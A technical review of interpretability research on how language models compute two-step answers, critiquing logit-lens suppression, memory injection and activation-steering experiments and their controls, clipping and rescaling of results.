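They first applied the logit lens at the last token. In LLaMA-2, the bridge entity's average reading peaked in the middle layers, before that of the final answer. The pattern was less clear in OpenAlpaca, where the peak layer varied between questions. Some failures also fitted the idea that a missing or weak bridge entity causes wrong answers. When asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, LLaMA-2 gave the country, "France", instead of its head of state. In another failed question, the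 reading for the bridge entity (the singer Donna Summer) stayed at or below chance level. But these are hand-picked examples, and a weak reading may accompany a failure without causing it.

The edit was meant to settle this. At the last token, and at one layer at a time, Li and colleagues lowered every token of the bridge entity to the minimum logit, applied their re-check to protect the answer, and ran the remaining layers. The effect of an edit at layer $\ell$ is the fall in the answer's output probability:

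$$\mathcal{E}_\ell = p(\text{answer}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{edit at } \ell) .$$

As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen tokens as in the bridge edit. In both models, the bridge edit had positive effects at layers 15 to 20, while the random edits had almost none at any layer. The researchers concluded that information about the bridge entity in the middle layers causally contributes to the answer.

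The two models differ in depth, so the matching layer numbers are less impressive than they look. Layers 15 to 20 are 47% to 63% of the way through LLaMA-2, but 58% to 77% of the way through OpenAlpaca.

### Clipping and rescaling

The paper plots the effects as colours and gives no average fall in percentage points. Li and colleagues processed the data in three steps before plotting:

1. For each question and layer, they replaced a negative effect with zero.
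2. For each question, they rescaled the effects across layers so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1.
3. They averaged the rescaled values over all the questions.

An invented example shows how much clipping and rescaling can change the average. Suppose an edit at layer 17 lowers the answer's probability by 0.1 percentage points in one question and 0.2 in another, but raises it by 9 in a third. Edits at all other layers do nothing. On average, the layer 17 edit raises the probability by 2.9 points. Clipping sets the increase to 0, which leaves reductions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Rescaling changes these to 1, 1 and 0, so the plotted average is 0.67.

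Rescaling also gives every question with a positive effect the same maximum, however small that effect is, so a fall in the correct answer's probability from 3% to 2% counts as much in the plot as a fall from 90% to 10%. The averages cover the whole dataset, including questions the models get wrong. In a later experiment on such failures, LLaMA-2 gave the correct answer's tokens an average probability of only 3.2%, so an edit could hardly lower it further.

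Long answers add another complication. If an answer's probability is the mean of its tokens' probabilities at one position, as in the formula Li and colleagues use for the lens, it can't exceed 25% for a four-token answer such as "United States of America", because the four probabilities add up to at most 1.

Clipping can even create an effect out of random scatter. If an edit moves the answer's probability up and down by normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average after clipping is

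$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s .$$

A scatter of 5 percentage points produces an apparent fall of 2 points, and a scatter of 0.5 points produces an apparent fall of 0.2. Results for the bridge edit will probably scatter more than those for the control, because the bridge edit is usually larger. It may also be especially large in the middle layers, where the bridge entity stands out most. A bridge edit with no average effect could therefore produce a bright band in the middle of the experimental row, above a dark control row.

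This explanation holds only if the two rows share a scale. The method description doesn't say whether they do, but they probably do. With separate scales, any control question with a tiny fall at one layer would reach 1 there, and the control row would look empty only if random edits almost never lowered the answer's probability. Other researchers can compute the unclipped averages with the published script. The most useful figures would be the median change in the answer's probability, in percentage points, and the share of questions in which it fell, both computed only on questions the model originally answered correctly.

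### Random tokens as a control

Suppressing random tokens doesn't hurt the answer. This doesn't show that the bridge entity itself matters, because a token drawn at random from 32,000 will rarely have anything to do with the question.

The tokens that fall along with "King" may include other writers' names and words connected with novels or America. A hidden state that merely combined "novelist" with "American" could then lose some of its support for "American", even if the model never identified the author. Rescaling can also make any direct push against the answer that remains after the re-check look large. When the answer has a probability of 50%, a fall of 0.1 in its logit lowers that probability by 2.5 percentage points.

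Better controls would be more similar to the bridge entity. For the *Misery* prompt, a researcher could suppress "Twain", another American novelist, and "Christie", a British one, adjusting each edit so that the token's logit actually changes by the same amount as for "King". If suppressing "Twain" weakens "American" as much as suppressing "King" does, the answer doesn't depend on King in particular. A large effect for "King" and a small one for "Twain" would be much stronger evidence that it does than the comparison with random tokens.

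The positive effects end around layer 20, which is some evidence against a purely direct push. Such a push would reach the output from any layer. It should also grow with depth, because without normalisation the logits and their distance to the minimum both tend to grow with the hidden state. Edits at layers 25 to 30 would then hurt the answer at least as much as edits at layer 17. An end around layer 20 fits better with the model having finished using the bridge entity by then. This is probably the best argument for the paper's interpretation, though it relies on the same processed plot.

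### Checking with module replacement

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximate guide to a hidden state, and they cite a second experiment, which doesn't edit logits, as partial support for the first. For a two-step question that the model gets wrong, such as the one about Giorgio Chinaglia's sport, they also run the second step alone, as "the home country of association football". They then copy the output of one attention or MLP module from the single-step run into the two-step run and measure how much the probability of the correct answer, "England", rises.

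Li and colleagues tried this at the last token and at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most. These layers are within the range where the logit edit had an effect, which they take as evidence that attention there gathers and uses the bridge entity.

The two experiments complement each other. The first removes information, while the second adds it and doesn't depend on the pseudo-inverse or the choice of random tokens. The second also keeps negative effects, but it still rescales each question, so it doesn't show the absolute size of the effects.

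The agreement about layers is less precise than "18 and 19" suggests, because the plotted results come from replacing modules in a window of six layers. A window centred near layer 18 covers most of the band from 15 to 20. According to the paper's appendix, a window of two layers was also enough to locate the important modules. The second experiment also uses only failed questions, so it shows what can repair a failure, which may differ from what the model does when it succeeds.

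A bigger difficulty is that the copied attention output may contain the answer. In the single-step run, the model is producing the answer "England", and attention at the last token may already have retrieved that word from the earlier tokens. Copying the output would then raise the logit for "England" without involving "association football".

Some evidence suggests that the attention output contains more than the answer. Li and colleagues' repair method, CREME, alters the attention weights so that a failed two-step question produces the attention output of its single-step counterpart. In one example, LLaMA-2 answered that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, was French, though Dupin was created by Edgar Allan Poe, an American. After a repair based on a question about the creator's country, the model also changed its answer about the city where the creator died from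 Paris to Baltimore. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that shared a first step with the repaired question but had a different second step.

The repair probably carries some information about the bridge entity, because a general push towards "American" might have helped with Baltimore but would be less useful for many other second questions. It also seems to carry some of the answer, since on unrelated questions the probability of the repaired answer rose by an average of 86% relative to its old value, though that value averaged just 0.3%.

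### The repeat on GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues repeated the logit edit on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using better-chosen questions. They kept only facts from MQuAKE that GPT-J could recall without examples in the prompt. A fall in the answer's probability is easier to interpret when the model could recall the answer before the edit.

At the last token, the lens reading for the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the reading for the final answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in the hidden state had a clear effect at layers 17 to 19, while suppressing a random token had none. Zhang and colleagues set negative effects to zero in their plots. Their control suppresses a single token, whereas a bridge entity's name may have several, so the control edit is often smaller.

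The effective layers start at the end of the bridge entity's peak. If later layers needed this copy of "King", removing it at layer 15 or 16 should also have hurt the answer, though attention may have restored the name from another token position after these early edits. Alternatively, the effect may follow the build-up of the answer, which is under way by layers 17 to 19 and might be most easily disrupted by a direct push then. Raw effects for each layer and the answer's lens logit after each edit would help separate these explanations.

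The most valuable addition is a comparison with single-step questions. In "The capital of Spain is", the model doesn't have to work out "Spain", because the word is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also suppressed the subject at the last token in these questions and found no significant effect except at the input layer. This is a much better control than a random token because "Spain" is just as closely related to "Madrid" in a single-step question as in a two-step one. If suppressing "Spain" directly affected "Madrid", the effect should appear in both.

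Two details weaken the comparison between single-step and two-step questions. In GPT-J, the lens showed no clear peak for "Spain" at the last token of single-step prompts, so its logit had less room to fall and the edit was probably smaller. The caption of the single-step plot also describes an edit to the MLP's input, while the main two-step result comes from editing the whole hidden state. A fair test would apply the same edit to both kinds of question and change the logit by the same amount.

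That test would be especially interesting on LLaMA-2, where Li and colleagues found that the subject of a single-step question did peak at the last token before the answer, much like a bridge entity. If suppressing "Stephen King" also lowers the score of the answer to "The nationality of Stephen King is", the effect isn't specific to working out an unstated intermediate answer.

### Whether MLPs perform the second step

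Zhang and colleagues also looked for the component that turns the bridge entity into the answer. They report that suppressing the bridge entity in MLP outputs has an effect at layers 17 to 21, and conclude that the last token retrieves the second fact from these deeper MLPs.

In the companion experiment, going by the equations, no later computation separates the edit from the measurement, so it can't support that conclusion. For single-token names and the least-squares map, requesting a change of $c$ in the bridge entity's logit changes the answer's logit by $c\,P_{ab}$ as a side effect. A researcher could calculate this from the unembedding matrix without knowing what any MLP does with "Spain". Differences between layers would come from the size of the edit and from the scores that the MLP output gave each token before the edit.

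The captions for the main result and for the LLaMA-2 repeat, which gave a consistent result, both match the equations. Only the caption for the single-step plot mentions the MLP's input, and using that input would have made the experiment a real test.

Stronger evidence for their claim comes from attempts to change facts in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues applied PMET, an existing method that rewrites a fact by altering MLP weights, to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. One edit changed the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. Accuracy was 64.3% when the changed fact was the first step of a two-step question, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", but 2.9% when it was the second step, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The unedited model had scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the original versions of these two groups, so the gap after editing is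 far too large to be explained by the second group being harder.

Changing deeper MLPs as well, using two-step prompts, raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 15.9% with PMET to 28.4% on a test subset. Two-step prompts on shallow layers gave 15.1%, and single-step prompts on deep layers gave 17.7%.

The results are consistent with GPT-J looking up the second fact late, in MLPs that the shallow edit didn't change. But GPT-J might instead have learned a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid, a shortcut that would also survive an edit to "The capital of Spain is". The bridge edit could help distinguish these explanations, since suppressing "Spain" should have little effect on an answer that comes from the shortcut.

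### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The step-by-step account also predicts that the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two, three and four steps. They included only questions for which the model got every step and the final answer right.

Their reading method, Patchscopes, uses the model to translate its own hidden state into text. They copy the state into a placeholder at the end of a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model's continuation mentions Stephen King, they count "Stephen King" as readable from that state. They repeated this three times per question and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity was readable.

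The table gives the average earliest layer where the first bridge entity can be read at the last token of the question's subject, and where the final answer can be read at the last token of the prompt. The last column gives the share of Llama 3 questions in which the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity.

| Steps | GPT-J: bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: bridge | Llama 3: answer | Answer first (Llama 3) |
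|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the answer appears before the first bridge entity only for Llama 3 on four-step questions. Liu and colleagues report no such inversion in two-step questions, which is true of these averages, but in their count of individual questions, the answer appears first in 37% of the 258 two-step cases where both entities were readable. The order in two-step questions is also less clear at the last token, where the logit edit operates. There, the bridge entity appears at layer 7.8 and the answer at layer 8.4 in GPT-J, while in Llama 3 the answer appears first, at layer 10.1, and the bridge entity at layer 11.8.

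The six-layer gap that Zhang and colleagues found between the two peaks in GPT-J has almost disappeared. Both findings can be true because they come from different measurements. A word can become readable at layer 8 and reach its highest lens probability at layer 22. Patchscopes may also detect information that $W_U$ misses in early layers.

Some of the early answers are probably accidents. Patchscopes often produces random text from shallow states, and random text tends to mention countries and cities, which are common MQuAKE answers. To address this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of generated texts that were least similar to the question. In four-step questions, Llama 3's answer still appeared before the bridge entity, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Discarding the least similar 90% separately for each question left a lead of 0.8 layers. The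 evidence for inversion in individual long questions is fairly good, but the size of the inversion is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also ran a causal test in which they added random noise to the subject of a question, took a hidden state or module output from this damaged run, and inserted it into an ordinary run at the same position and layer. In GPT-J, damage to states in shallow layers near the end of the prompt hurt the answer more than damage at the subject position, and the effect grew with the number of steps in the question. In Llama 3, damage at the subject position hurt more. The researchers suggest that models combine a step-by-step route with direct recall of a likely answer, and that models rely more on recall when they are weaker or the question is longer.

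This counts against a strict version of the step-by-step account, in which the model has no information about the answer until it finds the bridge entity, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the bridge entity. An early "American" may be a guess based on the words "nationality" and "Misery", which the model strengthens or replaces after retrieving King. Suppressing the bridge entity with a logit edit could test whether early answers come from direct recall. If they do, the edit should hurt performance less on questions where the answer was readable before the bridge entity.

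### Models that have to combine facts

Shortcuts are hard to exclude in models trained on ordinary text, where "Misery" and "American" may have appeared together many times. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided them in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 kinds of relationship. They trained the models on every individual fact and some multi-step questions, then tested them on new questions.

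With about 20,000 training questions, the model reached 99.9% accuracy on two-step questions. It needed ten times as many to reach 94.6% on three-step questions, and a hundred times as many to reach 100% on four-step questions. In the model that had learned four steps, Yao and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify all three bridge entities and the answer at the last token, but not reliably at any other position.

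Their causal test has an important advantage over the logit edit. To test the first bridge entity, they pair two questions that pass through different people at the first step but share every later person, including the answer. One question might go from Jennifer to Robert and then to Robert's teacher, Ann, while the other goes through Frank to Frank's advisor, who is also Ann. They copy the last token's hidden state from the second question into the first. If the later layers look up Frank's teacher, the result will be someone other than Ann. A fall in Ann's probability can't come from importing a different answer, because both questions lead to Ann.

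Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in the first layer and little effect in later layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in even later layers. This is strong evidence for step-by-step lookup in a model that has learned to do it.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, if attention patterns don't depend on the person in the question, the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ steps satisfies, for some sets of relationships,

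$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH} ,$$

where $p$ is the numerical precision in bits, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $H$ the number of attention heads. This says that depth must eventually grow with the number of steps. It places no useful limit on the trained model, however. With $d=768$, $H=12$ and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound would allow a single layer to handle four steps. The evidence for layer-by-layer lookup comes from the experiments.

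A model can also form the bridge entity and then fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts divided into two groups. The model saw every fact on its own, but its two-step training questions combined only facts from the first group. It eventually answered new combinations of first-group facts perfectly, and later improved on questions whose first fact came from the second group. When the *second* fact came from the second group, accuracy stayed near chance, however long they trained the model.

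The lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5, at the token for the first relation. To check whether the model used it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced that hidden state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. For example, the state for "King" from "the author of Misery" could be replaced with the one from "the author of Carrie". Early in training, the swap usually spoiled the answer. It did so less often as the model's accuracy on new questions rose, which suggests that the model had learned a common representation of the entity. Replacing the state with random noise did serious damage, so later layers were using the information in the original state.

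In the failed questions, the lower layers still formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had trouble using it to look up the second fact. When the model learned a single fact, the lower layers had already produced the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only passed it on to the output, so the upper layers were never trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Training only the upper layers further, on single facts supplied as hidden states, substantially improved performance on the failed questions, even though this training included no two-step examples.

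These experiments support the claim that transformers can learn step-by-step lookup, but they provide little evidence about how often large pretrained models use it. The prompt's word order may also affect where the bridge entity appears. The symbolic prompts give the starting entity, then the first relation, then the second, so the model can find the bridge entity one token before the end. In the questions about Jennifer, the starting person comes after all the relations, and the lookups happen at the last token.

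The *Misery* prompt puts the title just before "is". In Llama 3, the first bridge entity is often readable at the subject position by layer 4 or 5. Li and colleagues edited only the last token, so they left any such copy of "King" in place. Suppressing that copy at roughly layers 5 to 15 would test whether the model relies on it.

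## Adding a token: injection and steering experiments

Suppression tests whether a model uses a bridge entity it has already retrieved. If the model hasn't retrieved one, a researcher can supply one, for example by raising the logits of "Stephen King" in a middle layer and checking whether "American" becomes more likely. The same kind of edit can steer open-ended text towards a topic such as coffee.

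### Memory injection

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried this on GPT-2 five months before Li and colleagues published their suppression test. They suspected that GPT-2 fails many two-step prompts because it doesn't recall the intermediate answer, which they call a memory. Their main example is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", where the missing memory is "The Great Barrier Reef". They inject it as follows:

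1. Split the memory into tokens and make a list with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the memory's tokens and 0 for all others.
2. Multiply the list by the transpose of $W_U$, which adds up the columns of the memory's tokens.
3. Multiply the result by a strength $\tau$ and add it to the output of one attention layer.

If $S$ is the set of tokens in the memory, the hidden-state change is

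$$\Delta h = \tau \sum_{i \in S} w_i^T .$$

This is a step along the tokens' columns that uses no inverse or target value. Its size doesn't depend on how high the memory's tokens already score.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Adding a token's column of $W_U$ to the residual stream is therefore much like adding its input embedding, as if the token had appeared at that position. This may help the method in GPT-2, but it wouldn't help in LLaMA-2, which has separate matrices.

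The team tested 106 handwritten prompt pairs and 1,000 pairs generated from a database of linked facts. Each pair has a two-step prompt and a single-step prompt that states the intermediate answer. They tried every attention layer and values of $\tau$ from 1 to 15. The table gives the best setting for each case and the average relative change in the correct answer's probability. The last column gives the range of average changes when common words of various kinds were injected at the same setting.

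| Model and prompts | Answer, two-step | Answer, single-step | Best layer and $\tau$ | Change with memory | Change with common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 8.7% | 15.7% | 7, 3 | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 15.7% | 28% | 14, 10 | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.086% | 0.07% | 6, 5 | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.2% | 0.23% | 8, 9 | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

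The 424% gain is small in absolute terms, because a fivefold increase from 0.086% still leaves the answer's probability below half a percent. The gain also probably did not come from supplying a missing step. On the generated prompts, stating the intermediate answer in the text hardly changed the average probability of the final answer, and slightly lowered it in GPT-2 Small. One of these prompts asks for the citizenship of the director of *Lilli's Marriage*, Jaap Speyer. If GPT-2 does no better with his name in the prompt, injecting the name probably helps in some other way, perhaps by pushing the output towards anything Dutch.

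The handwritten prompts are better evidence. On these, stating the intermediate answer raised the average probability by about 80% in both models, and injection raised it somewhat less. The comparison is rough because Sakarvadia and colleagues averaged the changes prompt by prompt and left out outliers. In individual examples, injecting "Mount Everest" raised "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%, and injecting "Thor" into "The God of Thunder is the son of" raised "Odin" from 0.8% to 3.4%.

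Common words are a weak control for the same reason that random tokens are in the suppression experiments. "Thor" and "Odin" occur in the same texts, so their columns in $W_U$ may be similar, and adding one could raise the other without any lookup of Thor's father. With $u_a$ and $\sigma$ again standing for the answer's column after folding in the normalisation and the final scale, this direct push is

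$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma} \sum_{i \in S} w_i^T u_a .$$

A researcher could calculate it for every prompt and subtract it from the total change in the answer's logit. They could also inject "Freyja", a Norse goddess with a different father. If the logit for "Odin" rises as much as it does with "Thor", the model isn't using the injected name to work out the answer.

### Transpose against pseudo-inverse

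Li and colleagues reran memory injection on LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B as a baseline for their repair method, CREME. They searched over single layers and over strengths from 1 to 10, and tried three ways of mapping the bridge entity's tokens into the hidden state: the transpose of $W_U$, its Moore-Penrose inverse, and the explicit formula $W_U^T(W_U W_U^T)^{-1}$. The last two are identical when $W_U$ has full rank, so they effectively compared two maps. The transpose was always more effective, but they don't give scores for the other maps.

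Differences in edit size could explain this result, because the same strength produces edits of different sizes under the two maps. In the three-token example, injecting token 3 with strength 1 changes the hidden state by $(1,1)$ under the transpose and by $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ under the pseudo-inverse. The directions are the same, but a search up to strength 10 with the pseudo-inverse covers only the edits that the transpose covers up to strength 3.3. If the best edit needs a transpose strength of 7, the search will miss it with the pseudo-inverse, and the transpose will appear to be the better map.

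The gap could be wider in LLaMA-2-7B. If the columns of its unembedding matrix had an average squared length of 1 and the matrix's singular values were all equal, the pseudo-inverse edit would point in the same direction as the transpose edit but be $V/d$, or 7.8, times shorter. Matching the strength of 7 that Li and colleagues chose for LLaMA-2 would then take a strength of about 55 with the pseudo-inverse. Real singular values are uneven, and directions with small singular values lengthen the pseudo-inverse edit, so the true ratio could be quite different. But under the pseudo-inverse, a single token's logit can never change by more than the requested amount and usually changes by far less.

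Li and colleagues' measure of success also favours edits with side effects. They measure how much the final answer's probability rises, and an edit can cause that rise by acting on the answer directly. In the three-token example, suppose token 1 is the bridge entity and token 3 is the answer. For each unit the edit adds to token 1, the transpose adds one unit to token 3 and the pseudo-inverse adds half a unit. So even in a comparison at equal strength, the transpose could score higher because it has a larger direct effect on the answer.

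The best settings in the search make leakage a concern. In OpenAlpaca, the best layer was 26, its last, which leaves almost no computation to turn a bridge entity into an answer. The best strength was 10, the top of the range, so a stronger edit might have scored higher. In LLaMA-2, the best layer was 3, which leaves many layers for later processing but is outside layers 15 to 20, where suppression had its effect. Hidden states usually have smaller norms in early layers, so an edit of fixed norm is relatively larger there.

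The scores show the same pattern. This table gives the average probability of the answer before any repair and the average relative change under each method. The last row gives these figures for the repaired question's answer on unrelated questions, where a good method should leave its probability unchanged.

| | LLaMA-2: before | Injection | CREME | OpenAlpaca: before | Injection | CREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
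| Repaired question | 3.2% | +221% | +1,700% | 7.2% | +98% | +4,330% |
| Paraphrases | 2.3% | +30% | +799% | 7.0% | +45% | +2,371% |
| Same first step, new second step | 13.1% | +32% | +127% | 13.5% | +75% | +361% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.3% | +2,672% | +86% | 0.6% | +293% | +124% |

In LLaMA-2, the percentage increase in the answer's probability after injection was twelve times as large on unrelated questions as on the question injection was meant to help the model answer. The tiny starting probabilities inflate these percentages, but the pattern is what one would expect if the injected tokens made the answer more likely regardless of the question.

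Injection also made the models' original wrong answers more likely. In LLaMA-2, the right answer was more likely than the wrong one in 59.5% of cases before injection and 63.0% after it. In OpenAlpaca, the share rose only from 58.0% to 58.7%. CREME raised it to 87.5% in LLaMA-2 and 95.3% in OpenAlpaca. One reason injection helps so little is that models often stop at the bridge entity, as when LLaMA-2 answers "France" instead of naming France's head of state. Injecting "France" into such a question promotes the wrong answer. Li and colleagues found this kind of error in 36% of the 200 examples they classified.

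So the transpose's better performance is poor evidence about which map better conveys a bridge entity to later layers. Testing this would require matching the two edits by length or by achieved logit change, subtracting their direct effect on the answer, and comparing the remaining effects.

### Steering open-ended text

Bhalla and colleagues compared edits by length, and they tested the pseudo-inverse on a different task. They wanted to know whether the features that interpretability methods find in a hidden state also give control over the output. To compare the methods, they describe each as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a list of features $z$, a researcher edits one feature, and the decoder turns the edited list back into a hidden state:

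$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad \hat{x}' = z' D^{-1} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function, often the identity. For the logit lens, $D$ is $W_U$ and the decoder is its low-rank pseudo-inverse. The tuned lens adds its learned linear map to $D$. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. People or other models label the directions afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues also tested linear probes and steering vectors. They computed a steering vector by averaging the hidden states for sentences about a topic and subtracting the average for similar sentences without it.

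The ten topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", so that an answer could plausibly mention any topic. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model generated 30 tokens, and an edit counted as successful if the topic word appeared in those tokens.

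Strength settings aren't comparable across methods, so the researchers plotted success against edit distance, the length of the hidden-state change divided by the length of the original state. The two lenses generally had the highest success rate at any given distance, but ReFT-r1, a dictionary trained for steering with labelled topics, did better on Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits.

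The strengths used for the logit lens fit the leverage calculation closely. To bring a token with average leverage from a logit near zero up to the level of the top token, the multiplier $\alpha$ has to be about $V/d$:

| Model | Edited layer | $V/d$ | Values of $\alpha$ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18 | 7.8 | 0.5 to 19 |
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 65 | 50 to 130 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 111 | 100 to 230 |

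Even multipliers above 100 are unsurprising for Gemma, which achieves only about 1% of a typical request.

Edit distance isn't a perfectly fair scale either, because it includes any error from mapping the hidden state to features and back. For the sparse autoencoders, this error was 38% of the hidden state's original length in Gemma 2 and 164% in GPT-2 small, where the reconstruction was further from the original than a vector of zeros would have been. For the tuned lens, the error was 0.5% in Llama 2 and 32% in GPT-2 small.

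The logit lens's distance also includes its 52% error in Gemma 2. If this error comes from the directions that the low-rank inverse discards, it is perpendicular to the edit, so their squared lengths add. A total distance of 0.6 then includes an edit of only $\sqrt{0.6^2-0.52^2}$, or about 0.3. Without the error, the lens would probably look even better on this axis.

### The cost in coherence

A high success rate means little if the text is incoherent, so Llama 3.1 8B graded the outputs on grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues compared these grades with ratings from people, who scored 100 outputs per model without knowing how the outputs were produced. The correlation ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B.

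Lens edits damaged coherence less than the other methods did at a given success rate, but more at a given edit distance, because a lens edit has stronger effects for its length, both wanted and unwanted. The comparison at a given success rate is more useful to someone who wants the topic to appear in readable text. The logit lens reached a success rate of about 50%, and the tuned lens about 60%, while keeping coherence within a point of the unedited model's average.

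A small increase in edit distance can ruin the text. In Gemma 2, an edit with a distance of 0.6 steered a sentence about holidays towards yoga and left the text readable. In another example, at 0.7, the model gave its favourite song as "Yoga" repeated over and over. After allowing for reconstruction error, the edits themselves would measure about 0.3 and 0.47, so they differed by more than the distances suggest.

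Every method produced repetition when applied too strongly. In the yoga examples, only the lenses repeated words related to the topic, while an over-strong steering vector gave "initially initially initially". This difference didn't hold across topics, since an over-strong steering vector for San Francisco ended in a string of "Francisco". A strong logit-lens edit for the same city turned an answer about art history into "Francisco Goya" and then "Francisco" repeatedly. A list of logits doesn't include the order of tokens, so the edit can promote the parts of a name without making the model write the name.

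Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, was useless as a check. Once a word has appeared twenty times, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so repetitive gibberish gets a good (low) score.

Other forms of steering have similar limits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding an honesty direction at layer 19 often made responses incoherent when the added vector was longer than the median hidden state at that layer.

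Bhalla and colleagues also tried asking the instruction-tuned models to talk about the topic. They left out GPT-2 small, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Prompting produced more coherent text, for the level of success achieved, than any of the internal edits. This weakens the case for using logit edits to control models, but not for using them in experiments, because a prompt that mentions coffee can't show what a particular layer does with "coffee".

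### Why single words suit the lens

Adding a token's direction to the residual stream directly raises that token's output logit, even if no later layer reacts. The test then checks whether the token appears. A lens edit therefore acts on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that the model has or uses a concept of coffee at layer 18. Bhalla and colleagues don't compare the edit with adding a constant to the "coffee" logit at the output and leaving the hidden states unchanged. If that worked equally well, the success of the hidden-state edit would be little evidence that the model has or uses such a concept.

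Once "yoga" is in the output, the model continues from it as it would from any other word, so sensible text around it doesn't prove a deeper effect.

The results across layers are consistent with a largely direct effect. For beauty, coffee and dogs, the team repeated the experiment in every layer of GPT-2 small with $\alpha$ fixed. The success of both lenses rose sharply in the later layers, while that of sparse autoencoders and probes changed little apart from the first and last layers. A late edit passes through fewer layers before the output, and $W_U$ matches late hidden states better. However, the edit distance also varied between layers, and with much larger $\alpha$ the lenses succeeded in nearly every layer.

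The other methods may also have edited different information than the lenses did. The edit directions of sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those of the lenses, even when both methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that autoencoders, probes and steering vectors partly capture words already in the context, whereas a lens captures the word the model is about to output. An edit that fills a paragraph with beans and espresso machines would fail the test if it never produced "coffee". One of the autoencoder features labelled as coffee did sometimes encode beans. Probes classified the training and test sentences with 100% accuracy but steered poorly, probably because they had learned accidental differences between the sentences.

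Steering with the lens is much harder when no single word names the concept. With ten tokens per concept, the lens was better than most methods at adding religion to text while keeping it plausible, but no method was reliable across concepts and models, and prompting generally worked best. There was no token whose logit the lens could raise to make a model write in French.

A medical experiment shows that a word list can badly miss what a model represents. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and tested whether it recognised the dangerous ones. Probes on the hidden states separated dangerous from harmless cases with an area under the curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the logit lens ranked words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" around 13,000th on average at the last layer, even in the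 65 cases where the model warned of the danger. Only one of those cases had any such word in the top 100.

An answer about an emergency seldom begins with the word "emergency", so this isn't really a failure of the lens, but it leaves a logit edit without an obvious target. Basu and colleagues used the lens only to choose a layer, then steered along the difference between average hidden states for detected and missed cases. At one strength this corrected 6 of 79 missed cases but made 6 of 65 correct ones wrong. At high strength, a steering vector at the layer where the probe was most accurate corrected 19 and made 4 wrong. Clamping features of a sparse autoencoder changed nothing, though the team had trained it on only about 63,000 token positions. So replacing $W_U$ with a better reading method isn't enough by itself to control the model.

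### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on models newer than Llama 3 8B. In AxBench, an independent benchmark from 2025, Wu and colleagues also found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, but they didn't include the lenses. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with six kinds of internal steering, none of them based on $W_U$. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests whether 23 methods damage the model, and it also takes its concept directions from differences and patterns in hidden states.

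*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests whether changing a model's hidden state can make it call one tool instead of another. It compares four directions of equal length on 100 pairs of tools: the difference between the tools' average hidden states, the $W_U$ column for the first token of the target's name, the difference between the two tools' columns, and a random direction. The difference in averages works better than the $W_U$ directions over a range of layers where the tools become separable, but the $W_U$ directions work better near the output. None of the four works in sufficiently early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, all four failed on every pair at layer 8, and at layer 17 the $W_U$ directions succeeded on 1% of pairs and the other two on none.

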